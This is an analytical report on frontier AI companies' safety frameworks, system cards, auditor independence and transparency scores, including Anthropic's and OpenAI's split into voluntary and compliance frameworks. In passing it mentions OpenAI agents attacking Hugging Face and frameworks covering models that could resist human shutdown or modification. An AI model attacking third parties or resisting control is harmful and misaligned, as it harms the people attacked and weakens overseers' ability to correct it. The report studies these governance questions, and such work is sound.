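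The public would also have to trust the auditors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and too weak to deserve that trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free access and tokens, which Gyges considers valuable support. He adds that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, unlike a bank, which cannot drop a government supervisor it dislikes.

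Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's reports. He also speculates about funders' motives without proving that they influenced a finding. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic count against the idea that it approves whatever the company writes. METR said in May that the evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. But in both of its 2026 reviews of the February and August reports, METR agreed that the current risk was low or very low. The hardest test of its independence would come if METR concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should stop an important project.

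*Frontier AI Auditing* anticipates much of this objection. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and new payment models would reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. Governments would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

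These safeguards would address Gyges's complaint about authority better than anything in the current agreements, which the companies chose to sign. Some of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now evaluate OpenAI, so they have a professional interest in a larger role for auditors. They have also seen firsthand how little a company's public documents can reveal.

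Under the proposal, company boards and executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. Other readers might get a summarised or redacted version, even if the auditor were well supervised.

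## What do the revisions show about who is being addressed?

Companies seldom publish drafts of their safety documents, but readers can compare successive published versions. Safety frameworks show the clearest pattern. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework for its legal duties and kept the first as a statement of its own approach. The new frameworks cover the four risks in the EU Code, including one that neither company's original framework now tracks. System cards have changed for other reasons, mainly new models, mistakes and public criticism.

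### Anthropic's two frameworks

Until late 2025, Anthropic had a single framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its May 2025 version, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 19 December, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic presented a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

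Anthropic said it would use the new framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

The difference in firmness is easiest to see on a single topic, such as models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The description of the compliance framework below comes from Anthropic's announcement and from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, a critic who writes for the Midas Project. The description of the voluntary policy comes from version 3.4, in force since July 2026.

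| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Specific protections: filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, access controls for trusted users, searches for weaknesses, and security controls | An account of how Anthropic assesses and reduces the threat, with tiers of model capability |
| How firm it is | Anthropic "will" maintain or improve the protections; it only "expects" them to keep meeting its wider safety standard | According to Gallagher, no binding safeguards attached to the tiers |
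| Who checks or enforces it | Anthropic's board and staff, with an outside check of procedures about once a year | California's Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| How it changes | The board approves changes, and Anthropic publishes them by the date they take effect | Anthropic must publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |

Anthropic therefore makes its more specific promise in its voluntary policy, which is harder to enforce than its compliance framework. Breaking a promise in the policy wouldn't by itself violate the duty to follow the framework, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to a false claim in the policy.

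The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. SB 53 defines the term partly by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. In a footnote to the voluntary policy, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A California official who applied the legal definition to the policy would misjudge its scope.

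Gallagher considers the compliance framework a way to minimise legal commitments and predicts that other companies will copy it. The first claim is plausible, because a company has reason to promise less when it can be penalised for breaking a promise. SB 53 allows a company to revise its framework if it publishes and explains the change. This weakens one reply Anthropic could make, that safeguards change quickly and a detailed legal text would soon be out of date.

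### The voluntary policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the split. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the original commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were weak support for action by other companies or governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable national cyber agencies currently out of reach.

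Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, a promise meant to reassure outsiders also gave the company a reason to play down its test results.

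The rewritten policy contains three kinds of statement, which suit different readers:

- Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. Staff and outside evaluators can check these.
- Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to follow alone. They are mainly useful to governments and other developers.
- Goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. These aren't firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public.

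In December, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. The law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February, because that commitment was in the voluntary document. But Anthropic published its reasons at length, and SB 53 would have required little more if the commitment had been in the compliance framework.

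Later versions responded to narrower groups of readers. Anthropic acknowledged that version 3.1, in April, followed comments from people who had found two passages unclear. One was the threshold for automated AI research, which depended on AI doubling the rate of progress. This could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the output of each researcher. Anthropic said it meant progress in capabilities.

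In Anthropic's own example, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, or 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output might produce far less, because research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. Only a specialist is likely to notice this ambiguity, so the revision is good evidence that specialists read the policy and that Anthropic listens to them.

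Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, though it did not restore the earlier promise to pause. The clarification would matter to anyone who had taken the February rewrite to mean that the company would never pause.

Version 3.2, later in April, served an internal reader, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. It gave the trust regular briefings and the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules on when Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model.

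Version 3.4, from July, slightly increased disclosure to the public but slightly reduced it for most employees. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report, which it said its previous report already did. This brings the voluntary policy closer to SB 53's rules on redaction. The unredacted report used to go to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it must go to at least 200 of them, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely.

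The July version also changed the AI research threshold again. Anthropic now wouldn't consider it crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasonably wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. But an outside review of a heavily redacted report becomes compulsory only when a model crosses this threshold, so a reader who thought the old wording covered a speedup like that would think the change delays the review.

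### How legal texts shape the frameworks

A company's framework may resemble a legal code because the company copied the code or because the code's drafters copied the companies. A July 2025 mapping by Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues provides a baseline from before the rules applied. They compared the third draft of the EU Code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

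Much of what the Code asks for was therefore already common in some form. The mapping is a limited baseline because a passage can resemble a measure but commit the developer to much less, and Stelling and colleagues warned against treating their matches as evidence of legal compliance. The changes in vocabulary and scope that came after the final Code show more about who is being addressed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a legal text becomes a company policy. It is a template written in the voice of an imaginary developer, with blanks for a real one to fill in. The August 2025 version drew primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's survey of existing company policies. The November version added SB 53 as another secondary source.

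The November template has a key that separates passages derived from EU rules, passages derived from SB 53, and everything else. Its table of contents has a new entry for reports on the risks of internal use, which matches California's requirement for confidential summaries on that subject. In the section on timing, the imaginary developer promises new assessments "before making the model available on the market", which is the language of European product law. Although the text is nominally the company's own policy, it also mentions reports to the EU AI Office.

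In August, METR wrote only that its template might not match its view of an ideal framework. By November, it said that it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the text if there were no regulation. METR, which advises on safety, had therefore written the template for regulators and said it would write a different one for itself.

The Code also doesn't prescribe the hardest part, the danger tiers and the safeguards for each, so two companies could use the same headings and set very different limits. METR had to suggest its own tiers and safeguards. One of its proposed tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours.

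On 28 May 2026, OpenAI made a split similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) says its new Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

This table compares the companies' voluntary and legal documents. The columns for the two compliance frameworks are based on the companies' own summaries. For Anthropic, this is the July 2026 summary on its Transparency Hub.

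| Risk | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of 2025 | OpenAI, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Covered | Tracked | Covered |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Covered | Not tracked | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Covered | Tracked | Covered |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Covered | Not tracked as a category | Covered |
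| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered | Not tracked | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Not listed | Tracked | Not listed |

The voluntary documents differ from each other, but both compliance frameworks cover the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Both companies set their own thresholds for automated AI research, but neither summary lists it as a separate item. A company could still discuss it under loss of control.

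The mention of harmful manipulation is the best clue to the intended reader, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation in December 2025, when it introduced its compliance framework as a response to the California law. The July 2026 summary does mention it, and was published ten days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The hub doesn't show when the framework first covered manipulation, so Anthropic may have added it for European officials, or it may have been there from the start and been left out of the announcement.

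OpenAI is more explicit about writing for two regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's. This saves writing two documents, but a reader in California has to remember that "systemic" includes the risks state law calls catastrophic.

A separate compliance document can also change which promises outsiders can enforce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, it relied on the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has been able to argue that its legal commitments are in the compliance document, not the Framework. The company hasn't given this as a reason for separating the two, and a court might not accept the argument.

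### Changes to the OpenAI and Google frameworks

The next table lists the main changes to the two companies' own frameworks since April 2025. The last column is an inference from the content and timing of each change.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Reader it seems to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | "Persuasion" is no longer one of the tracked risks | A sharper focus on specific severe risks | The staff who run tests and decide on releases |
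| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | The actions of other developers can change the overall risk | Competitors and OpenAI's own leadership |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 adds harmful manipulation and covers models that could resist human control | New research and experience with the framework | Probably the AI Office, among others |
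| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of the framework | Models are reaching thresholds written mostly in 2023 | Officials and a public alarmed by recent attacks |

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded four risks, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, monitoring, and limits on political campaigning.

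The news for a general reader was the omission of mass manipulation and disinformation, which Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead emphasised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks and clearer guidance on testing, governance and disclosure. The two accounts are compatible but suit readers with different concerns. A shorter list of risks may be easier for an engineer to apply, but it removes a published standard that a voter worried about election propaganda could have used to judge the company.

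Thirteen months later, OpenAI restored manipulation to the compliance framework but not to the document that guides its own priorities, so the requirement in the EU Code is the most likely explanation.

The clause about rivals attracted attention because it seemed to allow OpenAI to lower its standards in response to competition. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* presented it as a sign of growing commercial pressure. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic made a related argument ten months later when it replaced its pause commitment. Both companies were partly addressing other AI companies, telling them that they couldn't count on unilateral restraint.

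Google DeepMind's change is the closest match between a voluntary framework and the new European rules. Version 3.0 of its framework came out about ten weeks after the final Code. In the Code, loss of control means people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, a phrase METR copied into its template. Google's announcement used almost the same words to describe the misaligned models that its framework would now cover.

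Google had been studying manipulation by AI models for some time and said the new threshold built on that research. The timing and shared vocabulary suggest that the Code influenced how Google described the risk, but they can't show that Google would have left the risk out without the Code.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the attack. It announced them at a briefing for reporters, along with stronger monitoring, safeguards earlier in development and a pause in some training. This suggests that it wanted to reassure the public, whatever prompted the rewrite.

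OpenAI also needed clearer wording for its own decisions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it had defended itself by calling its framework "ambiguous". Gallagher recounts that the company said its safeguards against misalignment applied only when a model with high cybersecurity skills could also act independently over long periods. It then conceded that it had no robust test for that second ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the original text clearly required the safeguards. Such ambiguity is a much more serious problem when a law requires the company to follow the text than when the text only states its intentions.

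Outsiders may keep using a framework after a company replaces it. *The Conscience Fallacy*, an academic paper from November 2026, still cites OpenAI's version of April 2025 and Google's of September 2025. It also lists Meta's policy under a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, formerly the Frontier AI Framework. "Superintelligence" names a corporate goal as much as a kind of risk, so the new title may be aimed partly at investors and recruits.

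### Cards that changed after publication

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a company adding safety information after criticism. Google made the model available in March 2025 without a card, describing it as experimental. Journalists and policy researchers objected because the company had promised governments it would report on the safety of its major models. Google published a card of about six pages in mid-April. Critics called it sparse, partly because it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google later added results from its tests for severe risks.

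The order of events supports the view that outside pressure led Google to publish fuller documentation, but Google had also said it would do so as the model moved beyond its experimental stage. Criticism may have affected the timing more than the content. Either way, people using the model in its first weeks had to decide whether to trust it without the information Google later published.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said the company had run additional tests. A week after the Deep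 Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven. It is clearer that the watchdog learned of the extra tests by asking, and that ordinary customers had no access to that answer.

OpenAI usually publishes addenda simply because it has changed its products. In autumn 2026, it posted an addendum for GPT-6 Luna, dated 29 October, and another for GPT-Rosalind-6 on its deployment safety site.

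Corrections are harder to follow than new releases. OpenAI recorded its September change to Astra's health scores in the card itself, but the site's updates page has no combined log of corrections to its cards.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a changelog to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. The first entry concerned a 10 July update to the model's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic included instructions for reproducing the result through its public programming interface. These are useful to researchers and to businesses with their own engineers, and they let sceptical readers check the result themselves.

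The June revision of the Claude Fable 5 card differed because it accompanied a product change. Outside criticism had led Anthropic to replace the hidden limits with a visible safeguard.

A company that keeps a change log still has to decide which changes to describe, and for whom. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025. On its public updates page, Anthropic mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. In the changelog inside the policy document, it states that it decided not to keep the earlier commitment.

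The difference became an issue two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises. The publication later updated the article to say that the updates page didn't highlight the change but linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed it. Anthropic had disclosed the change in the marked-up copy, but people who relied on the shorter notice learned only about the new commitment.

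## Does the intended reader change what gets reported?

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second safety framework once laws gave them regulators to satisfy, which suggests that readers affect what companies write. The timing alone can't prove this, because the companies' models, rivals and legal risks were changing in the same months. A proper test would have one company describe the same model to two readers at the same time. Nobody appears to have run one, but three comparisons come fairly close: one company answering questions from different people or organizations, companies with different customers, and one company before and after the law required it to report.

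Factors other than the intended reader could explain the differences in each comparison. A company may report little because it has too few staff to write more, has a secretive culture, releases models too quickly to document them, or has lawyers who fear a lawsuit. A company that lets people download its models may report more because users need the information to run them.

### One company, different askers

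The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, invites AI companies to answer a long public questionnaire about how they manage risk. The questionnaire is part of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed answers on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers 36 of the 39 questions at least partly by referring readers to existing documents, usually the company's Transparency Hub. On copyright, for example, it cites the hub and the training-data section of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card. An official who followed these references would read the same text as a customer or a researcher. The three answers without a reference concern incident reports, staff training and how users can tell that they are talking to an AI.

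In its written answers for the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says that it filters out websites it has identified as hosting pirated material, deletes duplicates so that a model is less likely to memorise a text, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted works. It also describes its internal oversight, including a board committee that supervises risk decisions and a joint board with Microsoft that reviews some launches.

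OpenAI told the OECD that it detects abuse of its models with automated systems, human reviewers and expert investigators. Its card for the o3 model, from the same spring, was much sparser on enforcement, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly comparison of what AI companies disclose. They quote only a line from it about the model refusing to generate an image when a request may break the rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 card had described reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans.

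OpenAI therefore gave an intergovernmental body information that it had mostly left out of the card. Officials may well care more about enforcement than the researchers who read cards do. But the OECD had asked how the company deals with vulnerabilities and incidents, whereas OpenAI chose the card's subjects itself, so the difference could come from the question rather than the reader.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, also questions AI companies and grades them on safety. Its report *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, by Cumming (2025), announced that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time and had given the public "critical new information". In FLI's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), however, Anthropic again answered mostly by referring to its cards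 and hub, even when asked about its unpublished whistleblowing policy. One of its few direct answers was that it notifies the US government when a model requires its level 3 safeguards or stricter ones.

Other companies were more forthcoming in the next round, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in July 2026. FLI asked each company whether it had released the version it tested. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model card. A researcher who assumed from the card that Google had tested the exact version it released would therefore have been slightly wrong. Google added that it gives more detail in its full reports on severe risks, and that it hadn't counted 3.1 Pro as a new flagship for the purpose of those reports.

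Critics could easily use some of OpenAI's answers to FLI against it, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was adapting its answers to please a safety group. It said that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. It also said that no written policy required it to notify an outside body if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

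OpenAI and Google both told FLI that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside testing. OpenAI added that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private. A gap in a card can therefore reflect the tester's wishes as well as the company's.

Anthropic may answer so often with references to save staff time, since adding a link is much faster than writing a new explanation. Legal caution could also explain it, because a company that describes a practice only once can't contradict itself elsewhere. Anthropic did the same for two very different askers, which also suggests a company habit. OpenAI's fuller answers may reflect a different habit or more staff time. The OECD also asked about parts of the business that a card about one model needn't cover.

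The main weakness of this comparison is that both questioners publish the answers. FLI tells companies that it will do this and asks them to leave out anything confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore writing for the public both times, with officials or campaigners among the likely readers. METR's reading of Anthropic's internal risk report is better evidence of what changes when a company writes for a private reader.

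### The reasons companies give for secrecy

When someone asks a company for a specific fact, the company sometimes has to explain why it won't provide it. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists the kinds of data used in training: public web pages, material from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* pairs that passage with more precise questions, such as the names of the five largest public datasets. Anthropic called this information proprietary. Wan and colleagues counted the same reply on 27 of their 100 points.

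| Company | What it keeps private | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The size of its training data and the mix of languages | Competitive advantage and intellectual property |
| Anthropic | The sources of licensed data | The same, and disclosure wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible |
| OpenAI | Detailed sources of training data | Trade secrets |
| Google | Training data and how it acquired the data | Someone could use the information to poison the data |
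| Google | Computing power and model design | Trade secrets and the danger of reverse engineering |
| Google | Environmental impact | No standard method of measurement |
| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | Its plan for keeping advanced AI under control | The field is changing fast and the solutions are uncertain |

Most of these reasons are about keeping information from rivals and attackers. Those reasons apply to any public document, so they can't explain why a company would disclose more in response to one public request than another. Google's reason for withholding environmental figures is less convincing than its others, since a company can publish an estimate and explain its method. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, both disclosed their energy and water use.

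### How the Transparency Index works

The best evidence on customers comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from several American universities launched in October 2023. It measures only how much a company discloses, so a company with an unsafe model can score well. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

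Every indicator has a minimum standard. For example, to earn the point for training data size, a company has to report the size to at least one significant figure, so "4 trillion tokens" is enough. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a fact and naming the organisation that has it.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports against the indicators. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and by the end of this stage scores had risen by almost ten points on average.

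| Company | Score | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Downloadable model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Company | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Company | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Company | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Researchers | No |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Company | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company | No |
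| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Researchers | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Company | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Researchers | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Researchers | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Researchers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Researchers | No |

The average was about 41. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, the seven companies from Anthropic down to Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

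### Do business customers get more?

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give developers a stronger incentive to disclose. A company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know whether the developer trained the model on pirated books. IBM uses this concern to advertise its Granite models.

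Amazon doesn't fit the pattern, because it sells its model to businesses but scored 39, slightly below the average. Its results matched Google's on 82 of the 100 indicators but Writer's on only 53, so its disclosures resemble those of another technology giant more than those of another business supplier. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for developers that focus on businesses.

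All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, so they could publish facts that the researchers couldn't have found. Comparing only the seven companies that wrote their own reports removes that advantage. Among these, the four business suppliers averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. That gap is 32 points, compared with 39 between the business suppliers and all nine other companies. Self-reporting explains part of the lead, but probably not most of it. With so few companies, though, one unusual firm can change an average a lot, and the business average falls to 59 without IBM.

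The lead also depends on the subject. This table compares the share of available points that companies earned in four areas.

| Subject | Average of the four business suppliers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Computing power | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Business suppliers disclosed much more about where their models came from, but no more about the dangers. This weakens the case that business customers lead to fuller safety reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI answer to researchers and regulators on safety, which may explain why they did better in that area. They also build more capable models, which present more risks to test and report.

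Competition may explain the rest of the table. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million in total. A leading laboratory would gain very little from the details of such a model, but a rival could use Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing figures to work out how to catch up. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most.

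IBM's score may reflect company culture more than its customers' questions. It earned every point on resources, including the one for describing how it organises its staff, which few software buyers would ask about. Nearly all its answers also followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied. IBM seems to have written with the Index in mind, perhaps because a high score would impress customers who never read the answers.

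Whether a developer releases its model weights is a weaker explanation. The five developers of downloadable models averaged 50 points and the other eight averaged 35. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are among the best-known downloadable ones, averaged 30, while Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. Releasing weights can still affect which safety tests a developer runs. OpenAI told FLI that because it doesn't release GPT-5.5's weights, it hadn't tested the model by training it to excel at dangerous tasks. It did run such tests on its downloadable gpt-oss models, which anyone can retrain, and published the findings.

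### Large laboratories and signatories of the EU Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, the companies disclose enough to avoid looking bad to journalists and policymakers who notice the rankings, and no audience gives them much reason to disclose more.

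Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, one for the terms of its reward scheme for reporting flaws and one for its data retention and deletion policy. The facts the two companies make public overlap heavily, even though they write very different answers to questionnaires.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, counting xAI's partial signature, averaged 45 points, compared with 34 for the others. The difference shrinks to about 4 points without IBM. Mistral, the only EU company in the group, signed in full and scored 18. The Code is unlikely to have caused the difference, because it came out after companies had prepared their reports. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, agree. Most of the gap arose from usage policies, and companies with large policy teams may be more likely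 both to publish these and to sign codes.

### What happens when someone asks

An older edition of the Index comes closest to an experiment. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies and scored them on 100 indicators, with an average of 37 points. About six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same indicators but asked the companies to submit reports. The average rose to 58.

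The companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company from the first edition that took part again published some. Several disclosed the computing power and hardware behind their main models for the first time. Others clarified how they enforced their usage policies or stated that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. The new information accounted for about half of AI21 Labs', Aleph Alpha's and Writer's points.

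The indicators stayed the same, so easier questions can't explain the rise. Companies had many of the missing facts and were willing to publish them, but did so only when someone asked for each one and planned to publish a score. Staff effort explains much of this, since a form with a deadline gives employees a reason to collect facts from different teams. The ranking also put the companies' reputations at stake. Participation was voluntary, so companies with something good to disclose were probably more willing to take part.

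The later fall from 58 to 41 is much harder to interpret because the 2025 edition was a different test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some standards stricter. A company could once earn a point by loosely describing a model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies also changed. In 2025, the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22 points, while the nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% a year earlier, and one that refused said its team was too busy.

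Some companies later disclosed less about the same subject. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped publishing a figure. AI21 Labs sells mainly to businesses, so having business customers doesn't guarantee that a company will keep disclosing the same information.

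In late July 2026, the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still listed the December 2025 edition as the newest. The journal article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) covers that edition too, so the Index had no scores yet from after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### xAI before and after SB 53

xAI looks like a good test of whether a legal duty changes reporting, because it disclosed so little beforehand. In the 2025 Index, it earned no points for information about risks or for safeguards in the model. SB 53 then required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model.

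The Future of Life Institute graded xAI before and after that date. The next table compares the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, with the July 2026 edition. The overall scores are averages of grades from a panel of experts, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
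|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | C | D |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D+ | D |

xAI's overall score almost halved. Its grades fell for risk assessment, its safety framework, governance and information sharing, and it already had an F in the other two areas. Yet FLI also lists xAI among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The reviewers objected that xAI provided no test data on automated AI research and had no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to the decision to release a model. A law can get a company to publish more text without getting it to do what reviewers want to read about.

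The grades are also a poor measure of disclosure. The mark for information sharing depends partly on a company's stance on safety laws, whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence and whether it answered FLI's own survey. Five companies answered the survey in 2026, but xAI didn't. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it couldn't consider the longer card that xAI published with Grok 4.6 in August.

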